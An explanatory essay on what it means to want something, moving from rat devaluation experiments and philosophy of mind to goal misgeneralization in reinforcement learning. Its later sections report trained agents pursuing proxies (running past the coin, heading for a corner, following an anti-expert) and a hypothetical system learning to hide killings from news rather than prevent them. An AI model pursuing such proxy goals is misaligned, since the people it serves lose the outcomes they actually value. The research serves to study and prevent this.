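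new Q = old Q + 0.1 × (r − old Q)

If the left lever now delivers worthless sugar, r is 0 and the lever's value falls to 0.45, then 0.405, then about 0.36. After three presses, the rat prefers the right lever. In a test with no food, r is also 0 and the value falls in the same way. But it would fall just as fast in a rat that still liked sugar, so only the model produces a difference between the two rats.

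Daw and colleagues propose that the brain runs both controllers and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Early in training, a model makes better use of a few experiences. After long training, the stored values are based on plenty of evidence, while searching through a model still adds errors at each step, so the brain shifts to relying on habit.

Some direct evidence links models with goal-directed action, though it comes from people. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, had 90 volunteers choose between pictures that each usually led to one screen and occasionally to another, where they might win a coin. After winning a coin on the screen a picture rarely led to, a model-based learner should switch pictures, because the other picture is more likely to lead back to that screen. A model-free learner would repeat the choice that paid.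 The experimenters then announced that the container for one type of coin was full, which made further coins of that type worthless, although each choice still cost a cent. People whose earlier choices had looked more model-based were better at passing up the worthless coins.

The matched schedules are a problem for this theory. In it, an action's value depends on the probability that a reward follows. Dickinson and colleagues had made that probability the same for both groups of rats, yet only one group responded to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson therefore base goal-directed control on the correlation between the rate of pressing and the rate of food, and use reward probability only for habits. In their theory, the influences of the two systems add together instead of competing.

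### When a rat fails the test

Pressing less after devaluation is good evidence that a rat has a goal, while pressing as before is much weaker evidence of a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that inferring a habit rests on finding no difference between two groups. The rat might keep pressing because it is confused, has forgotten which lever gives what, or fails to combine what it knows about the lever with how it now feels about the food. Gillan and colleagues similarly object that the test cannot distinguish a stronger habit from weaker goal-directed control.

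Rats can also keep working for food they no longer want when they have had very little training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, and the last group for a further 15 days. The rats were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training, but not at the start or late on. Long repetition cannot explain the insensitivity after two days.

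Overtrained rats usually stop quickly once the lever delivers the food they dislike. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals. In the test without food, they chose the right lever, and devaluation did not reduce their pressing. Once pellets were delivered again, the rats with an aversion to them pressed less. However, after extended training, mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* licked less at a devalued reward but kept pressing for it through five further days on which it was delivered.

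In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats could press for saccharin or cocaine and preferred saccharin. Three days of illness cut their saccharin drinking from 26.9 millilitres to 4.3, but in a test without rewards they still pressed the saccharin lever as much as rats that had not been ill. They plainly recognised saccharin and disliked it, but this knowledge did not affect the action that used to produce it. An animal can therefore represent an object well enough to refuse it and still seek it without using that representation. Similarly, a simulated mouse that learned to recognise cheese might run to the corner where it used to find cheese without using what it had learned.

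### Food, flavour or relief from hunger

When a rat does pass the test, it has represented the outcome in some way, because no food is present to see or smell. The toad's prey cells, by contrast, respond only when a shape moves in front of the toad. But "sugar pellet" is the experimenter's description, and the rat might represent the pellet only as something that relieves hunger, or as a particular taste.

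Relief from hunger is too general to explain the rats' choices, because sugar and grain both relieve hunger and the rats distinguished them. Selective satiety experiments show the same thing without making the rat ill. The experimenter lets a rat eat as much as it likes of one food just before the test. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats fed this way strongly preferred the lever for the other food. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, warn that eating one food for an hour or so may also dull the rat's response to its taste and smell, so the food's value may not be the only thing that changes. Either way, the rat must be keeping track of something particular to that food.

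Balleine trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then let half of them eat freely before the test. The fed rats pressed as much as the hungry ones unless they had eaten those pellets earlier when they were not hungry. If they had represented the pellets as hunger relief, being full should have been enough to make them stop. Lopez and colleagues found the same with thirst in rats that had learned to press while thirsty. They ran two experiments with 16 rats each, which combined into four groups of eight.

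| State when first given the drink | State during the test | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the 40% group differed reliably from the others, so the 107% is not evidence of a real increase. The rats in the 40% group had learned what the drink was like when they did not need it. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state.

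The same applies to illness. Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press for sugar solution in one session, then made them ill with a single dose of lithium chloride. The rats pressed less the next time only if they had tasted the solution again in between. Balleine and Dickinson propose that the illness first creates a hidden link between the sugar and nausea. When the rat tastes the sugar again, it feels disgust and learns from this that the sugar is now bad. The rats in the 1981 experiment would have had the chance to learn this, because the repeated pairings meant they were given the food again after the first illness.

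The psychologist Robert Rescorla found instead that after a single illness and no second taste, rats cut back on whichever action had earned the food. To reconcile the findings, Balleine and colleagues (2005) suggest that the effect depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for sugar solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately and half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats with the aversion did less of the second action but no less of the first. In another experiment, a second taste of the sugar reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Actions closest to the food seem to change with the rat's expectation of it, much as a dog's salivation does, while earlier actions seem to depend on the value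 the rat learned by tasting it.

Salt seems to be another exception. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares these findings with work by Robinson and Berridge, whose rats had only ever found a very salty solution disgusting. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt, the rats were immediately drawn to the cue that had signalled the solution, before tasting it in their new state. However, that cue required no learned action, so the result fits the reflex-like kind of expectation better than the kind that governs pressing a distant lever.

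Taste is the strongest candidate for what the rat represents. Experimenters have trained thirsty rats to make several responses for rewards that differed only in a minor flavour. The rats became less likely to make a response if the flavour it had earned was followed by illness, and more likely if that flavour was paired with sugar. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000), rats with damage to the part of the cortex that handles taste learned to press and pull normally, but eating their fill of one food affected their actions less than it affected those of undamaged rats. This difference appeared only when no food was present. The damaged rats seem to have had trouble remembering the food's value, which would make sense if rats normally remember it through taste.

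None of this shows whether the rat represents the food or only its flavour. The rat's equivalent of the yellow wax would be a pellet that tasted exactly like sugar but did not nourish it, and the rat would need some evidence to tell the two apart. The computational account does not settle the question either, because a model needs only some label for each outcome. In the two-lever example, "sweet thing" would work as well as "sugar".

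Still, the rat uses its representation of a food in more than one way. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that always earned one food with one action and then a second food with another. The experimenters stopped rewarding both actions until the rats stopped performing them, then delivered the first food for free. The rats resumed the second action, so the first food was working as a signal for what came next. Making that food unattractive did not weaken the signal. The rat could use the same food as a goal and as a cue, and only its use as a goal depended on wanting it.

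## A person who wants cheese

A shopkeeper can tell a customer that a piece of cheese is fake, which no experimenter can do with a rat. Suppose Ana wants cheese, and the shopkeeper offers her a wedge of starch and palm oil that looks, smells and tastes exactly like cheddar. She reaches for it. The shopkeeper then tells her what it is, and she puts it back and asks for real cheese. The wedge's look, smell and taste haven't changed, so her refusal can't be a response to them.

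The word "imitation" could be a cue she has learned to avoid. But she would also have put the wedge back after reading the ingredients, or after hearing that the shop sells nothing made with milk. It would be hard to list every piece of news that could change her mind. Dretske wanted this open-ended ability as a solution to the problem of distal content.

Accepting the wedge would not have shown that Ana lacked the concept of cheese. A vegan who misses the taste of cheddar knows what cheese is and might be delighted with the imitation. People can have a concept that plays no part in a particular choice, just as the rats' dislike of saccharin did not stop them from pressing for it.

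### What the concept adds

Ana's concept of cheese makes her largely indifferent to looks. She would turn down a perfect imitation, and she would accept a blue cube if she believed it was cheese. Children reason similarly about animals. The psychologist Frank Keil found that they think a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. People seem to assume that members of a kind share something hidden that causes their usual appearance, which for cheese is probably how it was made.

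The concept also supports inference. Ana knows that cheese comes from milk, so she can conclude that a wedge of starch and palm oil is not cheese, and that a friend who can't digest milk may not want real cheese. Shea (2022) points out in *Concepts as plug play devices* that most research on concepts has studied how people categorise things in front of them, though people also use concepts to work out what to do when nothing around them prompts the thought. Ana can plan to buy cheese while looking at an empty fridge. If the shop is shut, she can ask a neighbour or look up how to curdle milk with lemon juice, although neither milk nor a lemon looks like cheese.

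Finally, concepts combine. In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans made this a requirement, known as the generality constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, *c* is F and so on. If Ana can think that the cheese is cold and the bread is stale, she should also be able to think that the cheese is stale and the bread is cold. Ten concepts of foods and ten of properties would give her 100 such thoughts. She can also combine concepts in her goals, so she can want cheese that costs less than yesterday's, or cheese for everyone except the friend who can't eat it.

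How much Evans's generality constraint demands depends on how one reads it. In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau identify three things that Evans left open: what sort of ability the thinker needs, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many of the possible recombinations the thinker must manage. Evans seems to have excluded combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is prime", and allowed that the constraint might be an ideal that human thought only roughly meets. Ordinary people may fail the constraint if it covers every sensible combination, but it is nearly trivial if one combination is enough. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version of the constraint and for a weaker one.

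A rat might meet a weak version of the constraint if it can learn to get either of two foods from either of two levers, and can come to dislike either food. The constraint is therefore more useful for measuring how widely a creature can apply its concepts than for deciding whether it has any.

### Desire and its object

Brentano's point that wanting chocolate requires representing it in some way applies equally to cheese. Ana wants cheese in particular, and something has to make her desire a desire for cheese rather than for yellow wedges. A physical connection between her and some cheese can't do this, because she could want cheese even if there were none left in the world. The sun can shine on a garden only if both exist, but Billy can hope to meet a unicorn although there are no unicorns. Ana must therefore be in some state that specifies cheese whether or not there is any, and such a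 state is a representation of cheese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the appeal to things that may not exist owes more to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm than to Brentano.

A desire for cheese and a desire for something that looks and tastes like cheese are also satisfied by different things. If Ana had eaten the imitation and never found out, she would have wrongly believed that she had got what she wanted. The imitation would have satisfied only the second desire, even though she would have noticed no difference.

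This is a good argument that wanting cheese requires representing cheese "in some way", but a representation can be much less than a concept. On Neander's theory, a toad's prey cells represent something without giving the toad any concept. The argument also starts from the fact that Ana wants cheese, but whether a simulated mouse wants cheese is in doubt.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional strategy, which predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. He holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

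Dennett argues that this doesn't mean everything has desires. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but this gives us no new predictive power because we already knew it would stay put. With people, the strategy often predicts things that no other practical method could. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something if they didn't see that many other movements, by the same broker or a different one, could have placed the same order for 500 shares. Similarly, the prediction that Ana will end up with cheese would hold whether she walked, drove or telephoned.

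The strategy also limits which goals we can ascribe. Dennett points out that a thermostat that turns a boiler on and off has no concept of heat or of a boiler, though one could say that it wants the room to be warmer. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The thermostat could be given an eye that can spot shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that it must be cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It could also choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and so give more reason to describe its states as being about heat. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, similarly argues that it helps to describe an animal as seeking food when it does so in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs,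 and physiology alone would reveal nothing common to all those behaviours.

Dennett and Brentano agree that Ana wants cheese. Until the shopkeeper speaks, "she wants cheese" and "she wants something that looks and tastes like cheese" predict the same behaviour. Afterwards, only the first predicts that she will put the wedge back and try another shop. For a mouse in ordinary training mazes, "it wants cheese" and "it wants the yellow patch" predict behaviour equally well, and Dennett accepts that two interpretations can sometimes be equally good. If the mouse then runs to a yellow ball, the second interpretation becomes better. On Brentano's argument, what the mouse wants would depend on what it represents, so two mice that behaved alike in every situation could still want different things.

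The views conflict over a machine that behaves exactly as Ana does but works from a vast list of stored responses, one for every situation, with no internal state that stands for cheese. It wants cheese by Dennett's definition, but it can't by Brentano's argument. Dennett's reasoning suggests that nobody could build this machine. Giving a system 10% more inputs or behaviours tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over, so a brain of limited size needs a compact, extendable way of representing things. But Dennett treats this as a likely fact about how brains work, not part of what it means to want something. The dispute therefore hardly matters in practice for a creature as flexible as Ana. It matters more for simple systems, where a small mechanism could produce all the observed behaviour.

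Dennett also gives a reason to doubt that Ana's desire was that specific. Language often makes people ask for something more specific than they need. Someone who orders baked beans would be surprised if the waiter asked how many. Before Ana asked for cheese, there may have been no fact about whether she wanted cheese or only that taste.

### Wanting what one cannot recognise

Ana can want cheese even if she is bad at recognising it. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applies to all elms and to no beeches. As the New Statesman explains, Putnam attributed this to a "division of linguistic labour". Someone who can't tell mushrooms apart can still talk about chanterelles, because other people can identify them. Similarly, Ana can want Gruyère even if she can't tell it from Emmental. If the shopkeeper gives her Emmental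 by mistake, she hasn't got what she wanted, even if she never finds out.

Conversely, a system can be excellent at detecting a cheese without having a concept of it. For example, a scanner in a cheese factory might identify Gruyère more accurately than any person and do nothing with the result except open a gate.

Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound he calls XYZ instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet, not even an expert, could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have had the same thoughts and feelings, yet Oscar's word "water" applied to H₂O and his double's applied to XYZ. Putnam argues that "water" means whatever is the same liquid as the samples that people have called "water", and that it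 may take centuries of science to find out what that is.

Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head", which challenges the step in Brentano's argument that locates the object of Ana's desire in her own state. She must represent cheese to want it, but her internal state alone may not determine that what she represents is cheese. Dennett compares Twin Earth with moving a thermostat from one boiler to another. A thermostat would work in many different surroundings, but a person would notice almost any substitution unless the new planet were a nearly perfect copy of Earth. A maze-running network is much closer to the thermostat. If someone copied it into a game where yellow wedges were bars of soap, every activation could stay the same. Examining the network's activations might therefore show that it responds to yellow wedges, but not whether the wedges are cheese.

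Putnam says his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, which sounds odd if they are concepts of different trees. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science avoids the problem by distinguishing a concept, which refers to a kind of thing, from a "conception", the information someone uses to recognise and reason about it. In these terms, Putnam had separate concepts of elms and beeches but, for practical purposes, the same conception of both.

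The elm case doesn't extend to animals such as rats, which can't rely on a forester. But a rat does have a history of contact with one substance and not another, which is all the Twin Earth case requires.

### Valuing what nobody can observe

A latent variable is a quantity in a model of the world that is inferred from observations and never observed directly. Whether the wedge is cheese is a latent variable for Ana, who infers it from the wedge's colour and what the shopkeeper says. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that nearly everything people value is a latent variable. They care about trees, cars and other people rather than the light reaching their eyes, and they want a friend to be happy, not just to smile. They can also care about things they will never find out, such as whether someone who disappeared ten years ago went on to have a good life.

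An example with invented numbers shows the difference between valuing the look of cheese and valuing cheese. Two agents at a shop counter may each take one item. The first agent values an item at 1 if it looks like cheese and 0 otherwise. The second values an item at 1 if it is cheese and 0 otherwise. They can choose a wedge that looks exactly like cheese or a closed box. From experience of such wedges, both agents give the wedge a 90% chance of being cheese. They think the box has an 80% chance of containing cheese but only a 20% chance of containing something that looks like cheese, because this shop dyes most of its stock blue.

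The shopkeeper then says that the wedge is an imitation. Suppose she says this about 95% of imitations and, by mistake, about 1% of real cheeses. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the wedge is cheese is now

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

The expected values are as follows.

| | Wedge, before the news | Wedge, after the news | Closed box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the look of cheese | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Wedge both times |
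| Values cheese | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.8 | Wedge before, box after |

Before the news, the two agents make the same choices. The news changes the second agent's choice without changing how either item looks.

A third agent might value being sure that it has cheese. Suppose the shopkeeper offers a known imitation and a pill that will make the buyer forget this conversation and feel 99% certain that the imitation is cheese. The third agent values this offer at 0.99, which is more than it values the box. The second agent judges the offer by what it knows now, so it values the offer at 0. Wentworth thinks people's values are generally like the second agent's, in that people want things to be good, not just to believe that they are. This matters if someone builds an AI system to find out what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People would give low rankings to the worlds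 where they saw mass graves in news reports, and the system might learn that they prefer killings to stay out of the news.

If people value latent variables, someone who wants to help them has to know what those variables correspond to in the world. This is the pointers problem, and sometimes the variables correspond to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world would count as making them happy. Someone can still care about ghosts because, as Brentano argued, a representation doesn't need an existing object, but that doesn't settle what a helper should do. This may not matter much if the person would drop the idea of ghosts on learning the truth, but it matters a great deal if most of their other values depend on that idea.

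A variable can also exist in the world but be missing from another agent's model. For example, a helper might model Ana's kitchen only as quantities of fat, protein and water. To fetch her cheese, it would need a rule that identifies cheese from those quantities. The rule would have to cover borderline products, such as a block made from milk protein produced by yeast, and Ana's own concept may not settle whether that is cheese. If the helper adopts her model instead, it also adopts her mistakes about the world. Wentworth is more hopeful about things like trees. They form a pattern that occurs in many places, and studying one tree tells you about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern.

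Putnam suggests part of an answer for cheese as well. If Ana's variable refers to whatever is the same kind of stuff as the samples she has called cheese, the helper can examine those samples. It would still have to know which similarities make something the same kind of stuff. This approach also requires samples, and there are none for ghosts.

Behaviour can't fully reveal these values either. Wentworth points out that choices depend on a person's estimates of latent variables, and that they don't show how much the person values things their choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. Such values are awkward for Dennett's approach, because they produce little behaviour to predict apart from what people say.

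### What a goal representation contains

Recent work in cognitive science and reinforcement learning has tried to define goals more formally. Abel and Ho argue that goals must combine directly, before the agent works out what to do. They imagine a rat that sometimes wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best path. Averaging the two paths could send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the goals first, it can plan a path that collects all three. Ana also combines her goals when she plans a single trip for cheese and bread.

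Abel and Ho treat rewards in reinforcement learning as syntax. They take the semantics of a goal, meaning what it represents, to be a preference ordering over policies. Two quite different sets of rewards have the same meaning if they rank all policies in the same order, much as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" express roughly the same goal.

Some goals have no translation into the usual kind of reward. Abel and Ho cite a theorem to this effect from 2021, and a small invented case shows how it can happen. A mouse passes through two rooms, each with a blue cheese and a pink one, and takes one cheese in each. Its goal is to take matching colours. Suppose the reward depends only on the current room and the cheese the mouse takes there. The total for any policy is then one number for the first room plus one for the second, whatever discount applies, so

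V(blue, blue) + V(pink, pink) = V(blue, pink) + V(pink, blue)

where V is the total reward for the pair of choices. Both matching policies therefore can't score higher than both mismatched ones. A reward that also depended on the mouse's earlier choice would solve the problem.

On this account, the meaning of a goal need not involve cheese. If "get the cheese" and "get the yellow wedge" rank every policy the same way in a given set of mazes, they have the same meaning in those mazes, whatever the mouse represents. Although Abel and Ho call goals representations, this makes their semantics closer to Dennett's than to Brentano's.

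Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and suggest that goals shape an agent's concepts. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. A thirsty person counts various objects as cups because each would help them drink. The paper formally defines a goal as a preference over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. The agent treats distributions as the same state if its goal ranks them equally. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as equivalent, but if they also want coffee, they have to separate the routes that pass a café from the rest. By the same reasoning, if Ana only wanted something to melt on toast, she could put cheese and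 a good imitation in one category, but she would need to separate them once she cared about the difference.

This plausibly explains why people draw the distinctions they do, but it has trouble with cases where the customer never finds out. Suppose the shopkeeper says nothing and the imitation is perfect. Ana's actions and observations would be the same as if she had bought cheese, so if her goal is defined only over them, she can't prefer real cheese. Abel and Ho describe a similar restriction for agents that see only part of their environment, whose wants have to show up in what they can observe. Wentworth's agents care about the latent variable itself, so they can prefer real cheese even when they would never know the difference.

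## The agent that ran past the coin, and what training can settle

No one tells a game-playing program that a wedge isn't cheese. It learns its goal from the levels it trains on and the reward it gets there, and several goals may fit those levels equally well. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment to find out which of these goals an agent learns.

Hubinger's agent would learn to reach the end of small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it might get lost or still find the end. Hubinger worried about a third outcome, in which it would cross the larger maze without trouble but stop at the arrow. This kind of failure was later called goal misgeneralization.

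Such an experiment could easily have a trivial result, because if two goals earn the same reward in every training maze, it isn't surprising when the agent learns the unintended one. Hubinger therefore wanted a natural environment with many possible proxies, and guessed that agents would favour proxies that are easy to pursue and simple to define in terms of what the agent sees. Hubinger also expected that the agent would need to search internally for ways to achieve an objective. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the first experiments of this kind, point out that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without such a search, and they don't claim that their agents searched.

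### Running past the coin

CoinRun is an arcade game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Collecting the coin ends the level and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places within reach, the agents still coped with the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

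An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the experimenters worked out how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. Seeing the coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, though not enough to make them collect it reliably.

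Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced these failures, and doing so in more levels reduced them further. The network could therefore learn to go to the coin, but it had not done so before because running to the end of the level earned the same reward and was apparently easier to learn.

In another account of the project, Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe "move right" as a proxy in the agent's space of actions because, unlike a yellow coin, it does not correspond to a simple feature of the image. A mouse that goes to the yellow patch has to find the patch, whereas an agent that always moves right has to see the obstacles but needn't detect anything that marks its destination. In this respect it does less than the toad, which hunts only when it sees something worm-like.

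The agents might instead have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin. To check, Langosco and colleagues separately examined an agent's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Training adjusts the actor to score well by the critic's estimates. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

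So the programmers rewarded the coin, the critic assigned high value to the place beside the wall, and the actor moved right, which makes it hard to say what "the agent's goal" was. Only the actor chooses actions after training, so anyone who judges by behaviour will pick the actor's goal. Even a correct critic would not guarantee a correct actor, since the two can learn different proxies from the same levels.

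### Corners, keys and a red blob

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze based on Hubinger's idea, but reversed the roles of object and place. The cheese was the intended goal, and the place was the proxy. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner.

They then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the mice did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. However, the mice kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which surprised the experimenters because the corner was by then an imperfect guide. This was probably because heading for the corner still brought the mice close to the cheese. If the region is three squares by three, the cheese is in the corner square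 only one time in nine, but it is never more than two squares away in either direction, so a mouse that heads for the corner from across the maze goes very little out of its way.

In another game, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth having. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the mouse went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The top right corner of the screen shows pictures of the keys the mouse is already carrying, and sometimes the mouse spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures.

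The reward was correct in all these games. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, a red blob controlled by an expert visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When an "anti-expert" replaced the expert and visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and collected negative reward. The agent kept following even though, unlike most trained agents, it could observe its reward and so had evidence that something had changed.

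### A definition that looks only at behaviour

A mouse that runs to an empty corner and a mouse that wanders about both miss the cheese, but only one of them seems to be pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise with a method that Laurent Orseau and others proposed in 2018. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes through its environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

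p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first line is the agent mixture. Each R is a reward function that the policy might be pursuing, η_agt(R) is how likely that goal seems before anyone has watched the policy, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would take this path. Multiplying the two and summing over all goals gives p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing some goal. The second line, the device mixture, does the same for devices, where a device d is a fixed rule for choosing actions from observations. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its paths there, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ).

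Suppose a mouse takes a shortest route of ten steps to the corner of a 100-square maze, and each square is equally likely to be its goal. If a mouse heading for the corner would take this route half the time, that one goal adds 0.5 × 1/100 = 0.005 to the agent mixture. If the devices together predict the mouse's steps no better than a random choice among four directions, the device mixture is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. The agent mixture is about 5,000 times larger, so the mouse counts as goal-directed.

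Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on rule-generated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. One set of paths went straight to the goal's former position. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them, the same as for paths that went to the goal's true position. The probability was 0.07 for paths that imitated a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random everywhere else.

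The definition covers only paths and rewards, not what happens inside the policy. A mouse that plans a route to a place it represents gets the same score as a mouse that takes the same steps by following a simple rule. The result also depends on which rules count as devices. In the grid test, a device could detect only what kind of square was directly in front of it, which made it easy for agents to win. "Step towards the yellow patch" could count as either a goal or a device.

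Observers can also use the path to work out which goal the policy is probably pursuing:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

If each observed path is equally probable under "get the cheese" and "get the yellow wedge", the ratio between the two goals' probabilities stays the same as it was at the start, however many paths one observes. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful starting probabilities for goals are hard to define, and that the sums quickly become too long to compute in large environments.

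### How many telling levels are enough

The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of how many training levels must distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a level as distinguishing the two if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return under the intended goal by more than a set amount, C.

Their first theorem includes the earlier result that training for a high average return can stop at a policy that always pursues the proxy if distinguishing levels are rare enough. It also shows how badly such a policy can do afterwards. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and training stops within 0.02 of the best average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01, so training can stop there. If every maze after training is a distinguishing one with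 C = 0.8, the same mouse falls short of the best return by more than 0.8. The stopping rule would be certain to exclude this mouse only if distinguishing mazes made up at least 0.02/0.8 = 2.5% of training.

Their second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. Training now becomes a contest between the policy and an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is greatest. The aim, called minimax expected regret, is to make

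max over level mixes Λ of G(π; Λ)

as small as possible, where G(π; Λ) is the average regret of policy π on the mix Λ. Against the corner mouse, the adversary can pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which gives a regret above 0.8. A mouse that sees the whole maze could have no regret anywhere, so a tolerance of 0.02 excludes the corner mouse, however rare those mazes originally were. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within the tolerance is also within 0.02 of the best return on every possible mix of the available levels. They also prove the converse, that a policy with this guarantee for every mix must be an approximate solution to the minimax problem.

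The adversary needs to look for high regret, not just low returns, because a maze with the cheese walled off gives every mouse a score of 0 but no regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that looked for low returns, they found that for most of the training mixes, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, and the mice did not even learn to find cheese in the corner.

### The mouse-and-cheese experiments

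The experiments used three games on grids of 13 by 13 squares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested each policy on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random from a fixed mix, needed quite a large share:

| Game | What earns reward | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
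|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the mice still did well in ordinary levels and reached the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had learned to play the game.

Two regret-based methods approximated the adversary. Robust prioritized level replay stores levels on which the policy has high regret and trains the policy on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, to produce many variants of a useful level. Both methods require the best possible return for each level. In these mazes, a program can calculate it from the shortest path. For example, a mouse 20 steps from the cheese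 can earn at most 0.999^19, or about 0.98. In most real tasks nobody could calculate the best possible return, so the experimenters also tried estimating it as the highest return any policy had achieved on that level during training.

When 1% of training levels in the corner game were distinguishing levels, every regret-based method produced mice that went to the cheese, while ordinary training did not. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The other combinations each failed below some threshold because they came across distinguishing levels too rarely to store many of them. With no distinguishing levels in the training mix, ACCEL could succeed only if its changes to levels included moving the cheese away from the corner.

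Estimated regret caused a more serious failure in the keys-and-chests game, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so a policy is unlikely to get a high return there by chance. If no policy has yet done well on a level, the estimate of the best possible return is too low, and so is the estimated regret. The adversary then skips the levels that would have taught the mouse most.

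Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze and moved the cheese to each of 122 squares in turn. Some mice had mostly learned the right goal and found the cheese almost everywhere, but did poorly when it was in particular squares. An average score would have hidden these failures. Longer training helped a little. In the dish game with one distinguishing level in 1,000, continuing ordinary training past 200 million steps gradually stopped it from producing mice that went for the dish. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

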